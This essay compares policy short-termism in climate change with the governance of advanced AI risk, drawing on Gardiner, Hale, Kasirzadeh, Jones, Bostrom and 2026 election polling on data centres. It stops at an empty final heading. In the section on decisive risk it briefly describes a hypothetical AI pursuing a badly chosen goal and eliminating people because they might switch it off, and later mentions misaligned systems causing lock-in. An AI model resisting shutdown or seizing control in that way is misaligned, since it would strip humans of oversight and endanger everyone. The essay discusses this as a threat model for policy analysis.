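# Does governing advanced AI face the same short-termism as climate policy?

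## How short-termism works in climate policy, and what is being compared

Policy short-termism is the tendency of governments to give less weight to later costs and benefits than their stated aims require. Climate policy is the usual example. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to keep global warming within 1.5 to 2 degrees Celsius, but emissions rose by 2.3 per cent in 2024 to a new high, according to United Nations figures that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner cites in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*. Several scholars have asked whether efforts to limit the risks of advanced artificial intelligence will face the same problem.

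Climate policy imposes costs now for benefits that arrive over decades and centuries, mostly to other people. Harm from AI may arrive much sooner, while the ministers and executives who could have prevented it are still in office, or at least still alive. That should weaken short-termism, since people do not need to care about future generations to want to avoid a disaster in their own lifetime. But an official who looks only two years ahead can still neglect a harm that is five years away, and restraint still requires sacrifices today. A company that holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, and a government that forces it to hold back gives up some growth and worries that a rival state will not follow.

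In a chapter on abrupt climate change, Gardiner considered whether a nearer and more sudden disaster would remove the usual causes of political inertia. One difficulty is that people who expect to live through the disaster have a stronger motive to act, but not necessarily to prevent it. They also have more reason to adapt to it, and what they do to protect themselves may conflict with what later generations need.

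### Three accounts of the climate failure

The political scientists Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, built on an older idea. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had used the word "wicked" for problems with no clear end point and no opportunity to learn by trial and error. Levin and colleagues thought that this arguably fitted most policy problems, and named four features that make climate change "super wicked":

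- Time is running out. Campaigners for universal health care in the United States lost in 1993 and tried again under President Obama, but the climate goes on changing between one attempt and the next.
- The people who want to end the problem also cause it, because they too heat houses and drive cars.
- No central authority controls all the choices that matter. Even a strong global treaty would leave governments to coordinate across economic sectors and levels of administration.
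- Policies discount the future irrationally, much as a smoker does who knows the odds and lights up anyway.

Levin and colleagues also describe how this discounting repeats. A government promises emissions cuts for a later date, partly because it believes they will be cheaper by then. As the date approaches, the short-term costs look as large as ever, and the government puts the cuts off again.

Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, emphasises the conflict between generations. He cites an estimate that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be in the atmosphere after a thousand years. Today's warming therefore comes mainly from past emissions, and later generations will feel the full effect of today's emissions. Most analysts treat climate change as a Prisoner's Dilemma between countries. All countries prefer a world in which everyone restricts pollution to one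 in which nobody does, yet each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. Countries can escape this dilemma, at least in principle, because they deal with one another over trade and security and can agree on penalties.

Gardiner then replaces the countries with generations that never meet. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them restrict pollution, but each one does better by polluting once it holds power. The exception is the first generation, which gains nothing from the restraint of later ones. It therefore has no reason to start, and if it does not, the next generation has no reason to restrict pollution either. Penalties and reciprocity do not help, because no generation can punish an earlier one. In a later book of the same title, Gardiner calls this "intergenerational buck-passing". Real generations overlap, and Gardiner grants that this complicates the picture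 but does not think it removes the problem.

The third account is *Long Problems*, by the political scientist Thomas Hale (2024). A long problem is one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. In *Governing long problems*, an interview with Maertens (2024), Hale names three obstacles to solving such a problem. The early action paradox is that governments must act before anyone feels the effects, when the problem is most uncertain and voters think about it least. Shadow interests are the interests of people who do not yet exist and depend on the living to speak for them. Institutional lag is the delay between a change in a problem and the change in the institutions meant to handle it. Hale's example is the United Nations climate regime, whose members have never updated the definition of an industrialised country that they adopted in 1992.

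Hale attributes a large part of the delay to organised opponents, as well as to a failure of imagination. The blogger Milan, in *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded*, reproduces the passage of Hale's book that explains the opponents' advantage. Advocates of early action have to take up an obscure cause, build a coalition from groups with more urgent concerns, get the issue onto a crowded agenda and defend every gain indefinitely. Opponents can offer their supporters a quick win, and one victory may be enough.

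Short-termism may not be the main cause of the climate failure. Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, whose criticism Gardiner answers in *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, accept most of his analysis but regard the failure of the Paris Agreement as business as usual in global diplomacy. Fritsch wants the diagnosis to include capitalist energy markets. Melanie Pill, reviewing Hale's book for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, objects that better institutions achieve little where political will is missing or wealthy interests stand in the way. Gardiner replies to doubters in general that events in the past 25 years could have refuted his analysis and did not. That is a fair point, but someone who expected large treaties to disappoint would have predicted much the same record. The dispute matters for AI because, if rivalry between states and the money at stake are enough to explain the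 climate failure, AI governance could fail in the same way even if the harm were due next year.

### Five parts of the comparison

The three accounts overlap. Their claims can be sorted by subject into five parts, each of which raises its own question about AI.

| Part | What holds back climate policy | The question for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The people who pay for restraint and the people whom it protects live at different times, as in Gardiner's buck-passing and Hale's shadow interests | Will the harm fall on the people who are deciding now? |
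| Visibility | The cost of acting is plain and the harm is uncertain and remote, which is Hale's early action paradox | Will people see the harm, or signs of it, before they have to act? |
| Actors | Very many parties must change their behaviour with no authority over them, as Levin and colleagues stress, and each can free-ride, that is, enjoy the others' restraint without paying for its own | How many parties must hold back, and what does each gain by refusing? |
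| Irreversibility | Carbon stays in the atmosphere, so a second attempt starts from a worse position than the first | Could later decision-makers undo the harm? |
| Speed | Institutions stay the same while the problem changes, which is Hale's institutional lag | Can institutions change as fast as the technology does? |

AI may well be easier than climate on one of these and harder on another. If the causes and effects of an AI disaster lie within a few years of each other, AI is not a long problem by Hale's definition, and there are no unborn people whose interests need representing. The early action paradox can still apply, because it requires only that action come before the harm. Institutional lag can apply too. Hale derives it from the length of a problem, which gives the mismatch between institutions and the problem time to grow, but a technology that changes quickly could produce the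 same mismatch in a short time.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Advanced AI risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, whether because people lose control of a system, someone misuses it, or people gradually lose influence over events. These are very different events, and the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes them by the path that leads to the catastrophe.

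Decisive risk is the risk of a single abrupt catastrophe. The usual example is a system far more capable than any human that pursues a badly chosen goal and eliminates people because they might switch it off. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms. Each one weakens economic and political systems a little, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI-made propaganda has all but ended rational public debate, attackers use networks of household devices against power grids, surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself. The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows that such a path is conceivable, not how likely it is.

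Kasirzadeh likens the accumulative path to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where individually minor emissions add up to a significant total. This describes how the harms accumulate but doesn't establish how long they take. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the two paths has no units on its time axis, so accumulative harm from AI might still build up much faster than climate change. For decisive risk, nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts nuclear weapons, which a few powerful actors hold and which pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which adds up the small effects of everyone's choices.

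The five questions can therefore have different answers for the two kinds of risk. A decisive catastrophe would harm the people who took the gamble as well as future generations. The living would not keep a benefit while later generations bore the harm, so most of Gardiner's conflict between generations disappears. But there might be no smaller harm beforehand to alarm voters, and a single developer might be enough to cause the disaster. Accumulative risk would produce visible damage along the way and allow some time to learn from it. But it is much closer to climate change, because responsibility would be spread over many companies and users, no one product would account for much of the damage, and those who profited early could leave the worst of it to others. The two kinds of risk may also compound each other, since a society weakened by years of smaller harms would be less able to stop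 an abrupt catastrophe.

### Earlier comparisons of AI and climate

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, found all four of the features from Levin and colleagues in each of three AI problems: mass job losses through automation, the military use of AI, and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match human abilities across many domains. For AGI, most experts expected it within a hundred years, no intergovernmental body was dedicated to making it safe, customers who bought AI products were helping to pay for the next ones, and people were unlikely to postpone improvements in their quality of life for a distant benefit. He called the problems "entangled" because each can worsen the others. Mass unemployment, for instance, might bring to power a government that abandons earlier agreements on AI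 safety.

Some of these matches are loose. A forecast that AGI will arrive within a century is weak evidence that time is running out. Levin and colleagues also had in mind a natural system that nobody can negotiate with, whereas people set the pace of AI development and could in principle slow it down.

The incentives to cooperate do seem to differ between climate and AI. A country that keeps burning coal gets cheap energy, while a country that pulls ahead in AI may also get power over its rivals. But the difference is smaller than Gruetzemacher himself thought. He held that the analogy failed on incentives because all parties gain from cooperation on climate and not all of them gain from cooperation on AI. On Gardiner's analysis, however, the generation that has to start cutting emissions gains nothing from cooperating, and some governments may suspect that their countries would do better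 than others in a warmer world.

In *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, Doker (2025) fitted AGI to all ten of Rittel and Webber's original features of wicked problems, believing that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, though Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier. If Levin and colleagues are right that the ten features describe most policy problems, we learn little about climate change in particular from AGI's fit. A book chapter, *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, instead pairs the two subjects because both are deeply uncertain.

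The most direct comparison is by Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*. Ojanen's complaint is that researchers often put climate change, infrastructure and emerging technology under one heading without asking how they differ. It is an easy habit to fall into: Ojanen, in *Tackling Presentist Bias*, likewise lists climate change, pensions and emerging technologies together as areas where democracies discount future risks. The 2025 article compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes that affect their governance:

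- scientific certainty
- spatiality
- temporality
- linearity
- path dependence, or how far earlier choices narrow later ones
- accountability
- the capacity to address the problem
- the costs involved

Ojanen concludes that climate change involves a more evident conflict between generations than advanced AI does, and might therefore be the harder long-term governance problem. The two look more alike in extreme scenarios, because both could end in lock-in, which later decision-makers cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty. Climate lock-in could happen if warming crosses a tipping point, and AI lock-in could happen if an advanced system turns out to be misaligned, with goals its makers did not intend. Ojanen recommends precautionary measures against both.

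This verdict applies to AI and climate change only as long-term problems, and it rests mainly on timing, where AI has the advantage almost by definition if the harm comes early. An early date eases the conflict between generations, but it also leaves less time to respond, and speed is not listed separately among the eight attributes. Governments facing an AI catastrophe ten years away would not have to weigh the living against the unborn, but they would have less than ten years to agree on what to do.

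## When the harm comes and who bears it

On one view, AI differs from climate change chiefly because its danger is imminent. This is the main reason Ojanen thought climate might be the harder long-term problem. If the people who bear the burden of safety measures are also the ones protected, a government has good reason to act even if it ignores future generations. This calculation holds up fairly well, but people alive today also stand to gain from AI, and nobody knows how soon the danger will come.

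### A near harm and a distant one

A discount rate sets how much less a benefit or harm counts for each year it is delayed. At 3 per cent a year, one divides a harm by 1.03 for every year until it arrives. A harm of 100 therefore counts as about 86 if it is five years away and about 5 if it is a hundred years away.

| Discount rate | Harm of 100 in 5 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
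| 1% a year | 95 | 74 | 37 |
| 3% a year | 86 | 41 | 5 |
| 5% a year | 78 | 23 | 0.8 |

A harm a century away counts for almost fifty times as much at a discount rate of 1 per cent as at 5 per cent, so anyone who wants to put a value on climate damage has to defend a rate. For a harm five years away, using 5 per cent instead of 1 reduces its weight by less than a fifth. Governments could therefore take the risk of an AI disaster in the next few years seriously without settling what they owe to later generations.

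Individuals seem much less patient than this. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments that put the average adult's discount rate at about 33 per cent a year, although the estimates vary enormously. At that rate, a harm of 100 in five years counts as only 24 today. An early date for the harm makes a large difference to a finance ministry that discounts at 3 per cent, and rather less to a voter or chief executive as impatient as the people in those experiments.

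### Counting only the living

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would deprive an enormous number of future people of good lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments cannot base policy on this argument, because many people reject its premise and a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, and claim that governments should do far more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter.

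Shulman and Thornley start from three estimates by Toby Ord for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent. If that risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's risk of dying is at least five-ninths of 1.85 per cent. After a small allowance for Americans who will die of something else first, they estimate the average US citizen's risk at about 1 per cent per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

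The AI part of this sum is the least reliable. Ord's 10 per cent covers any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, including some that would leave most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as mass death, which overstates the risk of death. Spreading the risk evenly over ten decades may understate it for this decade. Ord reached his figure by multiplying two estimates, a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it does. If all of that 50 per cent chance fell within the next ten years, the risk from AI in this decade would be 10 per cent instead of about 1.

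In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI alone. US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 per cent of income every year to reduce it could be reasonable, provided the spending is effective.

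Most of Jones's model deals with that proviso. A society lives through a period of about ten years, at the end of which it faces extinction once. It can consume its income or spend some of it on reducing the risk, and these are the inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk which spending could ever remove | half | none to all |
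| Share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | half | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | 180 years of average consumption | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk materialises | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Discounting | about 1% a year | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | none | none |

With the baseline inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. If the initial risk is half as large, the figure is 8.3 per cent. When Jones drew the inputs at random from their ranges, the average optimal spending was above 8 per cent of GDP, and spending at least 1 per cent was worthwhile in most cases. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to counter a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

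These numbers are sensitive to how much safety a given sum buys, which nobody has measured. Jones's equation implies that, at a 1 per cent risk, the best amount to spend falls to zero if a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk. Safety research may well do better than that, but the baseline of one half is an assumption. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

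Discounting hardly affects this result. Raising only Jones's discount rate, from 1 to 3 per cent, lowers the best share of GDP to spend on AI safety from 15.8 to about 14 per cent. So if governments spend much less than their own valuations of life would justify, a low regard for the distant future cannot be the main reason. They may not believe the risk estimates, doubt that the money would achieve much, or hope that another country will pay.

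### Why the living might prefer to hurry

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safe. The interests of people alive today are less clear when the question is whether to hold the technology back, because they would receive its benefits as well as its harm. In an earlier paper, Jones found that quite large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended that model to include both pauses for safety work and economic growth that does not depend on AI. Including this growth weakened the case for accepting high risks.

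Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the argument furthest. He considers only people now alive, and compares never building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, with launching it immediately. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

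(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

that is, when 1 − x is greater than 40/1,400, or about 0.03. On these assumptions, people who care only about how long they live should prefer an immediate launch to none at all as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97 per cent.

Almost all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same sum would give a threshold of 33 per cent. The comparison is also only between now and never. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, and the threshold is then much lower. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

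(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), r is the speed at which research shrinks the risk, and ρ is the discount rate. Suppose that research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105, and that nobody discounts. People should then wait until the risk is down to about 19 per cent, which takes a little over nine years if it starts at 50. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, they should launch at 69 per cent, because waiting achieves so little while people go on dying of other causes.

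In Bostrom's basic model, a higher discount rate makes people more cautious about advanced AI, lowering the risk they will accept and delaying the launch. A failed launch would kill people at once, whereas most of the extra centuries of life from a successful one are far in the future, so an impatient person cares little about them. Discounting has the opposite effect on caution in climate policy, where it favours putting off emissions cuts because their costs come first and their benefits much later.

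The effect can reverse if life after the launch is better as well as longer, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life. Bostrom's equations imply that discounting favours an earlier launch when a year of life afterwards is worth more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times a year of life now. This threshold is about 1.2 if research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, and 3.4 if it removes 1 per cent. The table gives waiting times for the 10 per cent case, with a starting risk of 50 per cent.

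| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | Discounting at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | launch at 19% risk, after 9.4 years | launch at 15% risk, after 11.3 years |
| Twice as good as now | launch at 19% risk, after 9.2 years | launch at 25% risk, after 6.7 years |

The second row is probably closer to the decisions that companies and governments face. They mostly expect advanced AI to bring revenue, growth and an advantage over rivals within a few years. For them, short-termism would discourage restraint, much as it does in climate policy.

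Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* makes three main objections to Bostrom's conclusion. First, Bostrom leaves out future people, whose welfare was central to his earlier work. Second, he measures well-being and pays little attention to what people want. Häggström thinks most people would be appalled at the offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Third, Bostrom never mentions consent, and Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a gamble.

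Bostrom can answer part of this. He says that he has examined one moral perspective and left the other for later work, and that his models do not by themselves support any policy. The objection about preferences is harder to answer, because living people include those who want humanity to continue as well as those who want to reach 1,000. His way of adding up lives is also odd. In a footnote, he allows his risk of extinction to stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. That would make it worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain to give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, since 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Few people would agree to that, whatever they thought about the unborn.

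Even if one accepts the model, people alive today do not all have the same interests. Bostrom says old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. Age has a similar effect in climate policy, where older people will see less of the damage that restraint would prevent. So an early date does not fully remove the conflict between generations, and a milder form remains between older and younger voters. Bostrom thinks affection within families roughly cancels out, because the young also care about their parents and grandparents.

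Bostrom also describes a form of procrastination that would lead to too much caution. People may resolve to launch on a certain date, then prefer to wait when it arrives. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait a few more decades, each group could have good reasons to postpone the launch. This resembles Gardiner's buck-passing, except that each group postpones the technology, while in climate policy each postpones the restraint. Bostrom expects competition to prevent such delays unless a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

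### Does fear of extinction make people impatient?

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe there is a risk of extinction will care less about the future, and so will be less willing to pay to prevent extinction.

In their model, everyone faces a constant yearly risk m of dying individually and a constant yearly risk M of dying together with the whole species. Someone who may not be alive next year has a reason to enjoy things now. For a selfish person, the two risks count equally, and each year ahead counts (1 − M)(1 − m) times as much as the year before. For someone who cares about descendants as much as about themselves, individual deaths matter less, because children take the place of those who die. If the population is constant, m drops out completely, but M remains because extinction would kill the children too.

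If people raise their estimate of M from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year and discount for no other reason, the present value of a benefit 50 years away falls from 95 to 61 per cent of its full value. For a benefit 100 years away, it falls from 90 to 37 per cent. If each year of human life is equally good, the whole future is worth 1/M years of present welfare, so its value falls from 1,000 years to 100.

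This would hurt climate policy much more than AI policy. If the same people also discount at 3 per cent for other reasons, the rise in M reduces the weight of a harm in five years from 86 to 82, and that of a harm in a hundred years from 4.7 to 1.9. A public that took the threat of AI seriously might therefore become less interested in cutting carbon.

With a permanent yearly hazard, the paradox also applies to preventing extinction itself. Removing the risk for a single year is worth the probability of extinction in that year multiplied by the value of the future, or 1/M × M, which is one year of present welfare whatever M is. People who discover that the danger is ten times greater than they thought should therefore give up no more to remove it for a year. If they can reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points, they should give up only a tenth of what they would have before.

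If the risk comes from a single transition, the incentive to prevent extinction grows in proportion to the danger. Suppose humanity faces a risk of extinction once, when advanced AI arrives, and then returns to a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The future beyond the transition is then worth about 1,000 years of present welfare, so removing a 1 per cent risk at the transition is worth 10 years and removing a 10 per cent risk is worth 100. Jones treats the risk this way, and in his model the best share of GDP to spend on reducing it rises from 8.3 per cent when the risk is 0.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent when it is 1 per cent. Solving his equation for a 2 per cent risk gives about 23 per cent.

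Some of the impatience remains, because a 10 per cent risk at the transition reduces the value of everything after it by a tenth, but it does so once and not every year. In a related result, Growiec and Prettner find that if people know the date of extinction, their discount rate depends only on m, however near the date is. They also make an exception for cases in which people believe that an intervention would lower the risk. The practical question is whether the danger from AI ends. If every new generation of models brings a fresh chance of disaster, the risk is closer to a yearly hazard, and the paradox applies again.

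All of this describes how rational people would behave in a model. Growiec and Prettner do not test whether people who fear extinction save less or vote differently. They also mention a simpler explanation for the neglect, which is that people dismiss a risk that has never materialised.

### Forecasts and terms of office

How much imminence helps depends on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasts differ by more than twenty years. According to Häggström, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, expects systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as soon as late 2026 and perhaps a few years later. In July 2026, the forecasts on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median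 dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both medians assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely.

Part of the spread comes from definitions. The institute sets a demanding standard for AGI, which must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei also has a commercial interest in people believing that his company is close to its goal. But forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. Shulman and Thornley cite predictions made in August 2021 about four AI benchmarks. By June 2022, the best results on two of them were already outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 90 per cent probability.

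The current US presidential term ends in January 2029. Amodei's earliest date and the first Metaculus date fall within it, and the second Metaculus date falls near the end of the next term. The institute's dates are five or six terms away. All of these dates are for when AI might reach a capability, not for when a catastrophe might occur. Someone could misuse a weaker system earlier, or a powerful one could behave well for years before causing any harm.

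Even if the median forecast is late, AGI could arrive soon. If we take the experts' median of 2050 and assume for simplicity that the chance of arrival is the same in every year before then, AGI has about a 7 per cent chance of arriving in the next four years and a 17 per cent chance in the next ten. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave a median of 5 or 10 per cent for the existential risk from AI. At the lower figure, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.3 per cent over four years and 0.8 per cent over ten. The ten-year figure is close to Jones's baseline and well above the 0.24 per cent or so at which spending first becomes worthwhile in his equation. So even the slow forecasts support a large safety budget for the sake of people now alive.

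A politician might see the same figures differently. A 1-in-300 chance of disaster during one's own term is easy to leave to a successor, who will face similar odds and can do the same. In most of these forecasts, the harm comes within the lifetimes of today's voters but after today's office-holders have left office. Gardiner's problem of generations that never meet does not arise, because the voters who would suffer are already alive. They could in principle punish neglect, but they would have to do so before the disaster, based on a forecast.

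### Harm that builds up

The arguments from imminence all concern decisive risk, meaning a single abrupt catastrophe. In Jones's model, extinction comes once, at the end of a period. Bostrom assumes a single launch, although he says the real process may be gradual and expects his reasoning to apply there too. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people.

Accumulative risk has no comparable date. Its harms begin early, and some may already have begun, but the worst comes years later, in 2040 in Kasirzadeh's scenario. If that is roughly right, the delay is about 14 years, and at a discount rate of 3 per cent a harm of 100 would count as 66 today. The same harm from climate change in a hundred years would count for much less, so discounting alone would not excuse inaction on AI.

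As with climate change, the benefits come before most of the harm. A government that lets a harmful use of AI spread gets the growth and tax revenue at once, and adds only a little to the eventual damage. A later government inherits the accumulated damage, and any restraint it adopts will mostly help its successors. This is Gardiner's chain of buck-passing again, with terms of office in place of generations. Growiec and Prettner's paradox also applies most strongly here, because a society that grows more fragile each year faces something like a recurring hazard, with no single transition after which it would be safe.

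The comparison has limits, because much of the carbon people emit today will outlast everyone now alive, while a government could in principle ban a surveillance system or a propaganda tool and see some improvement within its own term. Kasirzadeh's date of 2040 is only an illustration. The process could take a decade or most of a century, and the longer it takes, the more of the harm falls on people who had no say in it.

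## Visible costs, unseen benefits and the effect of incidents

When a government pays for flood defences and the town stays dry, voters see the cost but not the damage they avoided, so they can't easily tell a successful precaution from an unnecessary one. Politicians are therefore likely to get little credit for preventing a disaster, whether it was two years away or ten. The best-known test of this idea uses disaster spending in the United States.

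### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,100 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so the results show what happened when a county received more money than usual.

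Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect. When a county's relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Yet preparedness spending seems to have saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1 per cent increase, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next four-year election cycle by 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million, which is about $7 for each dollar spent. Including later cycles raises the saving to about $15 per dollar, assuming 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent yearly depreciation. These figures are rough. Given the standard error, the first-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, and if the government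 funds the most urgent projects first, the next one will save less than the average.

Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters behave like this, and simple impatience does not fit the results. Relief in the year before an election earned about as many votes as relief over three years. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term earned no votes, so the problem was not just that a successor got the credit. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness spending is collective, so voters may ignore it because they receive no money from it, rather than because they cannot see the flood it averted. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

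Later surveys find more support for prevention. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) describes research in which voters preferred candidates who put prevention ahead of relief. It also cites a 2023 study that asked people to divide $100 million between the two, in which the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, the government gave it about 6 per cent. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically underestimate this support.

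Both sets of findings can be true, because people may favour prevention when asked about it and still choose a president for other reasons. A politician then loses little support by neglecting prevention, although a direct vote on it might well pass.

Climate policy has a further handicap because some of its costs are local and easy to see. The political scientist Leah Stokes studied wind turbines in Ontario, where climate policy had broad public support. The governing party still lost between 4 and 10 per cent of the vote in areas within about three kilometres of a turbine project. People living near the projects knew whom to blame, while those who benefit from lower emissions are spread across the world and mostly not yet born.

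### What people can see of AI

The economic benefits of AI are easy to see. In September 2025, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of US GDP but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth in the first half of that year. This overstates AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computing and much of the equipment is imported, and GDP does not count imports. Furman thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have produced about half as much growth elsewhere. Even so, a government that slowed AI down would risk growth it can measure every quarter to reduce a danger nobody can measure. President Trump regards the industry as an engine of the stock market, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

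Ordinary voters would notice less of the cost of AI regulation than of climate policy. A fuel tax appears on a receipt, but few people miss a model that a company never released. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that when focus groups heard that data centres help to run satellite navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built.

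Some workers may even see slowing AI as a way to protect their jobs, whereas cutting emissions threatens the jobs of coal miners. Young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, that they feared for the careers they were just starting. The visible cost of restraining AI therefore falls more on companies, investors and finance ministries than on the general public, although the companies can lobby hard.

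Data centres also reverse the pattern that Stokes found in Ontario, where people living near wind turbines bore a local cost of cutting emissions. People who live near a data centre bear a local cost of expanding AI instead. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

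### Concern and priority in the 2026 elections

In the elections of 3 November 2026, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centres. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. But 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and some only changed zoning or approval rules (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026).

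Polls differ on how much AI mattered to votes for candidates. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor.

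The gap probably arises because the two questions differ. A voter can call several issues major but can name only one as the most important. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports on a survey of about 80,000 voters, most of whom chose the economy or the state of democracy. Concern about AI was widespread but seldom anyone's first priority. Climate change has long had much the same standing with voters.

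These polls also provide little evidence about views on advanced AI risk. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good, but that harm could be anything from higher electricity prices to extinction. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the AI issues candidates campaigned on were job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. People already see, or think they see, harm in all three areas.

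Politicians responded to the pressure over data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new permits before the election. His opponent called it a pause in name only, and Abbott lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but about four in ten voters said they were voting to oppose Trump, so it is hard to know how many seats the party won because of AI.

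Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill mainly changes the rules for federal permits, so the margin does not measure support for restraining AI. No bill on the safety of the most capable models had got nearly as far.

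### After the Hugging Face intrusion

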